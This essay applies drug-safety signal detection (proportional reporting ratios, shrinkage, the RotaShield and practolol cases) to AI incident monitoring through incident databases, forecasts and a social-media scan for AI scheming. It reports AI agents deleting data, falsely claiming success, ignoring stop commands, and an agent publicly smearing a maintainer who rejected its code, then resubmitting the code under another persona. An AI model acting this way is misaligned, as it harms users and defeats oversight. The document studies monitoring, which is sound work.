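The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the reaction's share of reports for the drug, divided by its share for all other drugs:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (6 / 200) ÷ (998 / 99,800) = 0.03 ÷ 0.01 = 3

Evans and colleagues flagged any drug-reaction pair with at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and a value of at least 4 would arise by chance a little less than one time in twenty. Drug X has a chi-squared value of about 6, after the usual correction for small counts, so it passes all three tests and someone should look at it.

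The ratio is robust to some kinds of uneven reporting. If doctors become twice as likely to report any problem with drug X, *a* and *b* both double and the PRR stays the same. If they become more likely to report liver failure whatever the drug, *a* and *c* rise together and the PRR hardly moves. The PRR becomes misleading when doctors become more likely to report liver failure *for drug X*, as happens after a news story about that combination.

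Small numbers cause a different problem. Suppose that, from the rest of the database, an analyst would expect 0.05 reports of some rare reaction for a new drug, and a single report arrives. The observed count is 20 times the expected one, on the strength of one patient. Bayesian shrinkage deals with this by starting from the assumption that the drug and the reaction are unrelated, and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. *Challenges and Opportunities of Real-World Data* describes the effect as a pull back towards no association when counts are low. A simple formula, which *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib* applies to a cancer drug, adds a half to both counts:

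shrunken ratio = (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)

| Reports observed | Reports expected | Plain ratio | Shrunken ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 6 (drug X) | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 18.3 |

The ratio falls sharply for the single report but keeps most of its value for a hundred reports. Analysts often express the result as the information component, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so 0 means as many reports as expected and 1 means twice as many. They usually flag a drug-event pair only if the lower end of the 95 percent interval is above zero, and a single report leaves the interval far too wide for that.

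This caution delays the detection of real but rare reactions, which stand out only after more patients have been harmed. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) advises that the choice of threshold affects performance much more than the choice of statistic. A low threshold overwhelms staff with mostly false flags, while a high one delays or misses the true ones.

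### How much warning the method gives

Evans and colleagues applied their thresholds to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports from 1996 to 1998 and obtained 481 signals. Of these, 70 percent were reactions doctors already knew about, 13 percent probably came from the disease the drug was treating, and 17 percent, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The 70 percent is reassuring because it means the thresholds pick out real reactions, but it doesn't show how many they missed or whether they would have found the known ones before doctors did.

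The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) addressed both questions. For 191 products, the researchers listed the 532 reactions that regulators had added to the official product information between September 2003 and March 2007. Of these, 405 were on a standard list of medically important events. The researchers then applied a PRR rule to past reports in the European database to see when it would have flagged each reaction. The rule required three reports and a 95 percent interval entirely above 1.

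It flagged 217 of the 405 important reactions (54 percent) before the regulators had raised them by their usual methods, and 79 (20 percent) afterwards. It never flagged the other 109. Counting both groups of flagged reactions, its sensitivity was 73 percent, but only the early flags could serve as warnings. Those came an average of 2.45 years ahead of the regulators.

An office would have had to evaluate 1,561 flags, or 7.2 for each early catch. The other flags were not necessarily all false alarms, because a flag can be right but late, or can concern a reaction that regulators had not yet accepted when the study period ended. Even if they were, examining seven flags to catch one serious reaction two years earlier is a manageable workload.

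This comes close to the test that the weak-signal literature lacks, but the reference set contains only reactions that regulators eventually recognised, so a reaction that everybody missed can't count against the method. The 2.45 years are a lead over the regulators. The rule could flag a reaction only after at least three people had fallen ill and someone had reported their cases, so the warning could protect only later patients. The researchers recommended using the method alongside existing ones.

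Results are weaker when the reports come from the open internet. *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France* applied several thresholds to patients' forum posts and compared the resulting signals with those from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of reported reactions. Under the thresholds of Evans and colleagues, the posts yielded 32 percent of the VigiBase signals, and 68 percent of the forum signals matched one in VigiBase. Patients evidently do mention real problems online, but a regulator who relied on their posts would have missed about two thirds of the VigiBase signals.

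### RotaShield and practolol

On 31 August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Some infants in the trials developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another. It occurred in five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 who received a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The authorities still listed the condition on the label and asked doctors to report any cases to VAERS, the American reporting system for vaccines.

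*Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes ten reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination, received between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999. In the previous eight years, there had been four such reports for all other vaccines combined. Most of the infants fell ill after their first dose and within a week of vaccination. By early July there were 15 reports.

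The number of reported cases looked harmless when compared with the number expected by chance. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the manufacturer estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses. One week after each dose adds up to about 29,000 infant-years. At the normal rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, about 15 infants would develop intussusception in that week by coincidence. VAERS had 11 reports of cases that began within a week of a dose, but doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number might be much higher.

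The CDC therefore looked for records that covered every vaccinated child in a group. At Kaiser, a Northern California health-care provider, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among children who had never had the vaccine. The higher rate was based on one infant, and its margin of error ran from a slight protective effect to a fiftyfold increase in risk. Minnesota's data showed a similar rate of 292, based on a few more cases.

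On 16 July 1999 the CDC recommended postponing rotavirus vaccination until November. Its three sources of evidence were incomplete and none was conclusive, but all pointed to a link with intussusception, and a delay would do little harm. The next rotavirus season was at least four months away in most of the country, and the disease killed only about 20 American children a year. The same evidence would have been a much weaker reason to stop in places where rotavirus killed many more children (the worldwide toll was about 600,000 a year). Larger studies then confirmed the link. In one, vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely as others to develop intussusception three to seven days after a first dose. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the extra risk at one or two cases per 10,000 infants.

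The suspension came seven months after the first report, which is fast. It helped that the injury was sudden and distinctive, that it came within days of the dose, and that doctors knew to look for it.

Practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain as Eraldin, had none of these advantages. It damaged the skin, eyes, hearing and lining of the abdomen, sometimes long after patients started taking it. David Owen, then a health minister, told Parliament that the Committee on Safety of Medicines became aware of possible skin and eye disorders in June 1974, although it had received reports of other adverse reactions before then (Hansard). The drug left clinical use in December 1975 (Mann, 2007, *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction*).

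By the end of November 1978 the committee had 2,185 reports, with about 1,130 mentions of eye damage, 1,256 of skin reactions, 309 of deafness and 197 of sclerosing peritonitis, a thickening of the abdominal lining. The minister also said that most of these reactions had occurred before or during 1974 (Hansard, 1978), so much of the harm had happened by the time anyone recognised the pattern. Recognition probably came late because a patient with a rash, a painful eye and failing hearing goes to different specialists, each of whom sees one common complaint and has no reason to suspect a heart drug.

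More reports would have helped with practolol, but not with benfluorex, a French drug sold as Mediator. In 1999 someone in Marseille reported a case of heart-valve disease that they attributed to the drug. The report passed the surveillance filter by reaching the regulator, but then met the power filter. According to the independent drug bulletin Prescrire, the regulator buried the report and forgot it amid pressure from the company. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La responsabilité de l'agence européenne du médicament pointée du doigt* reported that French government inspectors later concluded the drug should have been taken off the market in 1999.

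### Publicity and the limits of a ratio

By April 1977, more than a year after practolol went out of use, the committee had received 1,350 reports about it (Hansard, 1977). It received 835 more over the next nineteen months. Patients and doctors were recognising old injuries after hearing about the drug, but anyone who plotted the reports by date of arrival would have concluded that the danger was still growing.

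Reports also rose after the RotaShield announcement. VAERS had 15 reports in early July 1999, and by the end of December it had 112 for illnesses that began before 15 August. Medical records or the infants' own doctors confirmed 98 of these, so the publicity had mostly prompted reports of real cases. This made the count more complete, but its rise could not show whether the illness was becoming more common.

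*Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a 2026 study of antidepressants in young people, notes that attention from the media or regulators can raise a known reaction's reported frequency and disproportionality without any increase in how often it occurs. Researchers call this notoriety bias. Suppose a television programme about liver failure prompts 24 more people to report it for Drug X. Liver failure then rises from 6 of 200 reports to 30 of 224, and the PRR jumps from 3 to about 13. If the programme is instead about headaches, and 400 people report those, liver failure makes up 6 of 600 reports, or 1 percent. The PRR falls to 1, and the drug is no longer flagged for liver failure even though the number of people with it hasn't changed.

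A high PRR is therefore a reason to investigate, not a finding about risk. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "signal" for something stronger than a statistical flag. After a flag, somebody must check whether the product information already lists the reaction, and then read the individual reports for the timing, the patient's history and other possible causes. It makes sense to commission a study with a proper comparison group only after these checks. The paper criticizes many academic papers for skipping these steps and presenting the ratio as if it were a measure of danger, a habit known as "pharmacovigilance syndrome".

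Careful reading can also give a few reports more weight than any ratio would. Cave gives the example of warfarin, a drug against blood clots. The MHRA received a few reports of calciphylaxis, a rare disease in which wounds do not heal. The reports were serious enough for its staff to begin an extensive search, which ended with a new warning in the product information.

### The same table for AI models

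UK researchers have likened their search of social media for AI misbehaviour to the Yellow Card scheme. A regulator with enough such reports could also compare models as Evans and colleagues compared drugs. The table shows 2,000 invented reports about three invented AI agents.

| | Deleted data without permission | Falsely said a task was done | Leaked private data | Other | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
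| Agent A | 12 | 60 | 4 | 124 | 200 |
| Agent B | 10 | 150 | 10 | 330 | 500 |
| Agent C | 14 | 390 | 26 | 870 | 1,300 |

Agent C has the most reports of every kind, including deleted data, perhaps because it has the most users. Deletions make up 6 percent of the reports about agent A and 1.3 percent of those about the other two agents combined (24 of 1,800), which gives A a PRR of 4.5. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many people use each agent. A also passes the other thresholds easily, so its developer should find out why deletions make up a larger share of its reports.

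In the second column, false claims of success account for 30 percent of the reports about every agent, so each has a PRR of exactly 1 and none gets a flag. This is a serious weakness of disproportionality, which finds what is unusual about one product and so misses a fault that all products share. The European guideline assumes that the comparison reports cover a diverse selection of medicines, most of which don't cause the reaction in question. That assumption is much less safe for AI, because a few companies make most of the widely used models and train them in similar ways.

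Routine screening also assumes that a drug's effects stay constant. A drug remains the same molecule from year to year, but a developer may change an AI model within weeks, sometimes without changing its name. If agent A went through four versions while the reports came in, and only one of them deleted data, the pooled figure understates that version's fault and makes the other three look faulty too. Splitting the row by version fixes this but leaves very few reports in each cell, and shrinkage then pulls the ratios back towards 1. The average lead of 2.45 years in the European test is longer than many models stay in use. Finding out which alarms were false can take even longer. Venning (1982) searched textbooks, literature databases and regulators' files covering 18 years to see whether early suspicions about drugs had proved correct.

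A single cause can also produce many kinds of failure. Suppose a developer's training method rewards an agent for appearing to finish its work. The agent might invent test results, delete a file that causes an error, hide a failed step, or switch off a check that blocks it. If users submit two reports of each, there are eight reports of one fault, but no column in the table reaches the minimum of three. Practolol posed a similar problem because its injuries were spread across hospital departments.

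Categorizing reports also requires judgment. Drug regulators code reactions with MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary arranged in levels, and researchers have tested which level works best for screening (the second finest). AI has no agreed list of failure types, and its public incident databases have large gaps. When an agent falsely reports that it ran a test, one user may call this a lie, another a hallucination and a third a bug. Merging these labels could create a flag that disappears when they are separated.

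AI developers have a great advantage over drug regulators because they can repeat the event. No doctor may give a suspect drug to a thousand more patients to see who falls ill, but a developer can give the same model the same task a thousand times in an afternoon and count the failures. The follow-up that took the CDC months in 1999 might then take a day, and the number of runs would supply the denominator. This requires the developer to have kept the exact version of the model, and the report to include the user's instructions and whatever files or tools the agent could reach. A vague complaint on social media seldom includes these details.

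## The AI Incident Database: what public incident records can predict

AI has no equivalent of the Yellow Card scheme, so researchers mostly count AI failures from collections of news stories. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a public archive to which anyone can submit a case. Its founder compares it with aviation's archive of past accidents and argues that companies without such a record keep making the same mistakes. The database may also help predict future failures if they resemble the ones already in it.

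### Two collections of news

Contributors to the database send in news articles and, less often, court filings, academic papers or social media posts. Editors decide whether each submission describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, and they group articles about the same event under one incident number. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) used a complete copy of the database from 27 July 2026, which contained 1,597 incidents.

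The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident (it caused harm), a hazard (it could plausibly have led to harm) or unrelated. They also label the individual articles, and if those labels disagree with the event's, the event takes the majority label. The OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards on 10 November 2026 and about 19,660 on 5 December, an average of 29 new entries a day.

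The monitor therefore has about twelve times as many entries as the database without covering twelve times as many failures. Its software adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit or investigation that makes the news months later will probably become a new entry. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched both collections for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The monitor had 77 matches, but only three cases were left after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. Six of the database's 12 matches concerned individual people.

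### From an event to an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six hurdles an event must clear to enter the database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, make a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. An event must clear all six, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a fatal robotaxi crash has a 90 percent chance of clearing each hurdle and an unfair decision by credit-scoring software has a 50 percent chance. About 53 percent of the crashes would reach the database, but only 1.6 percent of the unfair decisions. If the two were equally common, the database would contain about 34 crashes for every unfair decision.

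Differences in how visible incidents are may be just as large. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that news coverage favours incidents that are novel, emotive or deadly, so it tends to leave out technical failures that killed nobody. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a distinct event to report. Both collections also lean towards English-language news.

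A few people strongly influence what enters the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 84 percent of the 5,866 submissions they counted, and that most contributors who described their methods submitted stories they happened to read. One person compiled about half of the reports. If that person became interested in deepfakes or stopped contributing for a while, the yearly totals could change even if the rate of AI incidents did not.

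Entries also arrive late, and some kinds arrive much later than others. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving cars and a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. A few very late entries affect an average more than a median, but the gap is still large enough to distort comparisons. In any recent month, deepfakes will seem to be increasing relative to car crashes because more of the crashes are still missing. Some delays last years, as with a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest was in the local news in October 2022 but whose case was added to the AI Incident Database in September 2026.

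Definitions and methods change too. The OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024 and then began relabelling its earlier entries, so a jump in its incident counts around that date could come from the software. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model does to many people.

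### A check against California's crash reports

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report every collision to the state within ten days, which gives researchers a rare chance to check the database against a fuller record. Abraham and colleagues compared the two month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. The state received up to 22 reports a month, while the database had at most four incidents. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.2, which was not statistically significant.

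The researchers also used each record separately to sort each month into a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance. The records didn't cover quite the same events, because the database's cases seem to have included some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas with a human supervising. Even so, self-driving cars get unusually heavy press coverage, so the database probably doesn't track less publicized failures any better.

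Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who read the individual reports can do better than the statistics. They picked out three turning points from the entries alone: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in June 2022, and the October 2023 incident that led Cruise to leave the market. But they already knew this history, so this is weak evidence that a panel of experts could have recognised the turning points at the time.

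Their work on deepfakes looks more promising for early warning. After they adjusted the counts for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, a lasting increase appeared in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts rose sharply, which would be a useful lead time. However, the algorithm that detected the increase had data up to September 2025, so the result doesn't show that it could have done so in 2022.

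### The forecast for 2030

In January 2026 a team from a forecasting hackathon published a prediction of how many incidents the database will record each year up to 2030. They used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of separate events. It assumes that incidents occur independently and that the expected yearly number grows by a constant factor. The counts had turned sharply upward around 2021, so the team allowed the growth rate to change there. If λ(*t*) is the expected number of incidents in year *t*, a model of this kind has the form

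log λ(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − 2021)

The last term is zero until 2021 and then adds *c* to the slope. With invented values of *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.3, incidents would grow by about 11 percent a year before 2021 and 49 percent a year afterwards. The team also gave recent years extra weight, so that the model would respond if growth sped up.

The latest year is always incomplete, so the team scaled up the count so far according to the usual pattern of reporting. If the database has 120 incidents by the end of June, and in past years it had 40 percent of the final total by then, the full-year estimate is 120 / 0.4 = 300. The team used a separate logistic regression to predict how the total would divide among seven areas of risk. They then ran many randomised simulations to obtain a range that should contain the true figure nine times out of ten.

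In a backtest, the model was trained on earlier years, and its predictions for 2022 to 2024 were compared with a simple baseline that extended the recent average. The model did not beat the baseline every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. It forecasts a 6- to 11-fold rise in recorded incidents by 2030, with the fastest growth in malicious use, misinformation and failures of system safety.

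Spread over five years, that is growth of 43 to 62 percent a year. Booth (2026), reporting for TIME, puts the rise from 2022 to 2024 at 50 percent a year, so the forecast largely extends the recent trend. That trend has held so far. The database grew from 1,200 incidents in mid-October 2025 to 1,597 in late July 2026, a pace of about 500 a year. Two years of 50 percent growth from the 233 incidents recorded for 2024 would give 524. Some of the new entries concern old events, so the match may be partly luck. Most forecasters were also extending trends before the oil shock of 1973, and this method can miss such sudden changes.

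The forecasters acknowledge that the database contains only public incidents and that relying on one person for half the reports may have exaggerated some areas of risk. They also acknowledge that the model ignores future regulation and lets growth continue indefinitely, although it should slow once most people who want AI have it. I also see two problems with the backtest. The team built a bend into the model knowing about the upturn after 2021, which a forecaster working at the end of 2021 would hardly have seen. They also used the backtest's errors to set the width of the final range, which left no unused data to test that range.

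Even an accurate forecast would predict only how many incidents the database records. A sixfold rise from 233 would mean about 1,400 incidents a year, or about four a day, and the editors may not be able to keep up. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), greater interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine, and this second effect probably matters more. The OECD notes that incidents have already fallen as a share of all AI news.

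Incidents can increase without AI systems becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures and surveys of chatbot use to estimate that 4 million American chatbot conversations in 2024, and 12 million in 2025, involved a request for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60 percent to 33 percent. These estimates are rough. The researchers calculated a 59 percent chance that use had grown while the harm per conversation fell, a 10 percent chance that harm per conversation had risen, and a 32 percent chance that the data were inconclusive.

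### The chance of an unfamiliar failure

A forecast of totals can help an agency decide how many investigators to hire, but it gives no warning of a new kind of failure. Suppose a model correctly puts the expected number of incidents next year at 500. Chance would typically move the count by about 22 in either direction, so nobody would notice three cases of something unprecedented in the total. Splitting the total by area of risk doesn't help, because the shares of the existing areas must add up to 100 percent, so the new failure has to be counted in one of them. Sidhu and colleagues say that a classification based on technology from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Mengesha and colleagues also acknowledge that their method will not identify new mechanisms of harm.

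Statisticians do have a way to estimate how often something new will turn up. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed it during their wartime codebreaking, and ecologists use it to judge how many species they have yet to see. If a record contains *n* cases, and *N*₁ kinds of case appear in it exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ *N*₁ / *n*

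We can see why by removing one case at random. The probability that it was the only one of its kind, and so is new compared with the other *n* − 1 cases, is *N*₁ / *n*. When *n* is large, the next case to arrive has almost the same probability of being new.

If analysts sorted a database of 400 incidents into 60 types of failure, 12 of which occurred only once, the chance that the next incident is of an unseen type would be 12 / 400, or 3 percent. Among the next 100 incidents, about three should belong to types missing from the original 400, and there is a 95 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). A safety team could reasonably conclude that it should keep some staff free for surprises, but it would not learn what the surprises will be or how much harm they will do.

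The answer depends heavily on how finely the analysts sort the cases. These figures are also invented.

| How analysts sort the same 400 incidents | Kinds that occur once | Estimated chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| 7 broad areas of risk | 0 | 0 percent |
| 60 types of failure | 12 | 3 percent |
| 250 detailed descriptions | 180 | 45 percent |

Each row is valid, but an estimate is useful only if a new category would call for a different response. If a developer has already seen a chatbot give false medical advice about livers, false advice about kidneys is probably not a new kind of failure. Whoever makes the estimate should choose the categories before counting.

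The method also assumes that cases arrive independently from an unchanging mixture of kinds. AI incidents break both assumptions, since one faulty product can cause many incidents and a new model can fail in ways that were impossible the year before. After a major release, the true chance of something new is probably higher than the estimate. Duplicates also lower the estimate. If the OECD's software entered four of the 12 one-off incidents twice, *N*₁ would fall to 8 and the estimate to 2 percent. The estimate also applies only to the next *recorded* case. Journalists prefer novelty, so a news-based record probably contains too many unusual failures and too few repeats. This is a rare advantage of news bias for early warning, because the first dramatic case of a new kind is more likely to be covered than the fiftieth.

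The Good-Turing estimate might work best as a check on the categories. If the share of one-off cases rises month after month while the categories stay fixed, either the systems are failing in new ways or the categories no longer fit them, and in both cases someone should read the reports.

### What companies disclose and what they detect

Companies know more about their own failures than journalists do, but they tell investors little about them. Chincholikar and Chawla matched 307 incidents from the database to 21 US-listed companies and searched each company's main securities filings for the following 12 months. Only four incidents were identifiable in the filings. Another three appeared only as a lawsuit or investigation, and because a second reader classified all three differently, the researchers treat the total of seven as an upper bound. In 278 cases the company had only warned in general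 terms about the same kind of technology or harm. The researchers also read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had marked as undisclosed and found nothing their search had missed.

The law requires companies to disclose in these filings only what matters to investors, so a missing incident is not evidence of wrongdoing. The sample is also narrow, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounting for 238 of the 307 incidents. It excludes private companies such as OpenAI, although *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Still, the filings are nearly useless as early warning, because investors read about the damage only after it was done. Two of the four identified incidents came with large losses: about $304 million at the property company Zillow, which closed its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes,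 and $478 million at General Motors for restructuring Cruise.

Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. These incidents were faults in running services and did not necessarily harm the public, but they suggest that a company relying only on its monitors would miss many incidents. The evidence may also be scattered among the model's developer, a cloud provider and the company whose app uses the model, so that none of them has all of it. Making a monitor more sensitive produces more alerts than staff can check.

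The review's most important point for early warning is that AI has no widely used system for collecting near misses, whereas the nuclear industry has had one since 1979. Near misses seem to be plentiful. According to *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by AI agents, most of which had caused no known harm in the outside world. That is many times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database.

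### Repeated failures and priorities

Public records are more useful for failures that have already happened once. The Kansas police lieutenant had used a network of licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife. The database added his case in the same month as another, in which a California officer had used the same company's cameras to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. From October 2022, a police department elsewhere could have acted on the Kansas arrest, without any forecast, by checking which plates its own officers were looking up and why. It could have done this without switching the cameras off. Nobody knows how many departments would have found nothing, but an audit that finds nothing uses only some staff time.

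One well-described case is enough for this purpose, even without a denominator. But the people who run similar systems need to hear about it soon, and an entry that arrives four years late is little help to them. A developer can also turn an old incident into a test for its next model. When an Australian patient found that an AI note-taking tool had falsely recorded a history of taking psychedelic mushrooms, the case gave every maker of such tools a specific error to look for.

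The records can also help set priorities, but this use requires more care. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share is rising, intermittent or declining. These shares have the same strengths and weaknesses as those used in disproportionality analysis of drug reports, and they are most informative for harms that are about equally likely to make the news. The counts can help a regulator decide between two kinds of deepfake fraud, but not whether deepfake fraud deserves more attention than children's dependence on chatbots, because dependence so seldom produces an event that a newspaper could report.

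## A scan of 3.4 million social media posts for AI misbehaviour

When an AI agent deletes someone's files, the owner may post a screenshot even if no journalist would cover the story. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collects such posts through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds. *Scheming in the wild*, the study behind the project, searched posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. It is AI's closest equivalent to the scans that foresight practitioners run, with a chosen source, a planned search and several rounds of sorting.

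The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A goal is misaligned if it differs from what the AI's user or developer intends, and the pursuit is covert if the system hides its actions, aims or abilities. An agent that deletes a database against instructions is misaligned, but it is scheming only if it also conceals something. The researchers also collected cases with only one of the two features and called them "scheming-related", since they may be precursors to scheming.

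Until then, most evidence of scheming had come from experiments. Critics objected that experimenters often contrived situations that encouraged bad behaviour, and that a model might act differently if it recognised that it was being tested. Posts about ordinary use largely avoid both problems.

### From posts to incidents

The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word linked to scheming or an expression of alarm, and included evidence in the form of an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. Their more than 1,000 search terms included "gradient hacking", "yikes" and the skull emoji.

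| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed a lenient first filter | 183,420 | 5.4 percent |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.5 percent |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78 percent |

A cheap language model first filtered the posts, with instructions to miss as few real cases as possible, so it kept anything borderline. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic, then read the remaining posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9. When in doubt, it was instructed to assume an ordinary error and choose the lower score. It also had to mark down jokes, advertisements, complaints about political bias, and cases where the user had tricked the AI into misbehaving.

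The scale mainly measures the strength of the evidence. An unsupported claim scores 2. Posts at 3 and 4 include some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible. At 5, a transcript or screenshot makes a scheming-related explanation more likely than a mundane one, although the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. A 7 should concern a sceptical expert, and a 9 requires unambiguous proof of serious scheming. About three quarters of the 698 incidents (516) received the minimum qualifying score of 5. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8.

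The researchers removed duplicates in three steps. Software first sorted the 895 posts into 809 groups based on similar wording in their summaries. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same action within 60 days, if their texts were at least slightly similar, which left 690. Finally, the researchers had every group of three or more posts inspected, and the corrections brought the total to 698. More than half of all the duplicates (112 posts) were about one story, in which an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring repeated commands to stop.

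The last step miscounted incidents in at least one case. Five posts about the coding tool Replit became five incidents, although two were later reports of events already on the list and a third was a round-up of several agents' mistakes. One of the events, the deletion of a company's live database, seems to be the one Fortune reported in July 2025, three months before the study period began. The study describes this step as a manual review, but its software list gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool used for it. A few such errors hardly change a total of 698. However, nobody inspected the groups of two, so the number of wrongly merged incidents is unknown.

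### How many of the flagged posts are real

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose the base rate, the share of all posts that describe a real case, is 1 in 1,000. If a filter catches 95 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other posts, its precision, the share of flagged posts that are real cases, is about 9 percent.

| | Real cases | Other posts | Total |
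|---|---|---|---|
| Posts examined | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Posts flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |

Precision is 95 / 1,094, or about 9 percent. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real cases that the filter catches and *f* the share of other posts that it wrongly flags,

precision = *b* × *s* / [*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

With a base rate of 1 in 10, the same filter would have a precision of 91 percent, which is the reason for filtering in stages. Applying a second filter with the same error rates to the 1,094 flagged posts would keep about 90 real cases and 10 false ones, raising precision to 90 percent. This works only if the two filters make different mistakes, and a well-faked screenshot could pass both.

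The second model flagged 895 of 183,420 posts, or about 1 in 205. If none of the posts had described real AI misbehaviour, an error rate of 0.5 percent would have produced about the same number of flags. The value of the data therefore depends on whether the model's actual error rate was well below that.

The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two experts scored each post, and the consensus was normally the average of their scores. Nine language models then scored the same posts three times each. The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones:

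κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two sets of scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

On this scale, 1 again means perfect agreement. The two experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their consensus, the best result of the nine.

The model's agreement with the experts' consensus can't be compared directly with the experts' agreement with each other, so it doesn't show that the model outperformed them. Averaging two people's scores cancels some of their individual errors, so anyone will tend to agree better with the average than with either person. If kappa behaves like an ordinary correlation, a third expert as reliable as the first two should score about 0.76 against their consensus. The model's 0.77 is therefore about what one would expect from another expert, and it may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the best of nine models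 on the same posts they used to report its score.

A test this small can show that the model uses the scale much as experts do, but it can't establish precision. The researchers deliberately included examples of each behaviour, so real cases were far more common in the test than among the 183,420 posts. The sample was also too small to detect a low false-positive rate. A rate of 0.5 percent would account for every flag, but even if all 52 test posts had been innocent and the model had flagged none of them, the true rate could still have been above 5 percent. Ruling out a rate of 0.5 percent would take about 600 innocent posts with no false flags.

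A much easier check would be for experts to read a random 200 of the 895 flagged posts without seeing the scores. If they judged 160 to be real cases, precision would be about 80 percent, give or take six points. At five minutes a post, one person could read all 895 in two working weeks. The researchers instead mostly read the highest-scoring incidents and those of special interest. A second sample, from the posts the filters rejected, would give an estimate of how many real cases the filters missed.

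### The matplotlib incident

The examples the researchers published are detailed enough that most of the data is unlikely to be noise. The only incident to score 8 began in February 2026, when an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. It also resubmitted the code under a different persona.

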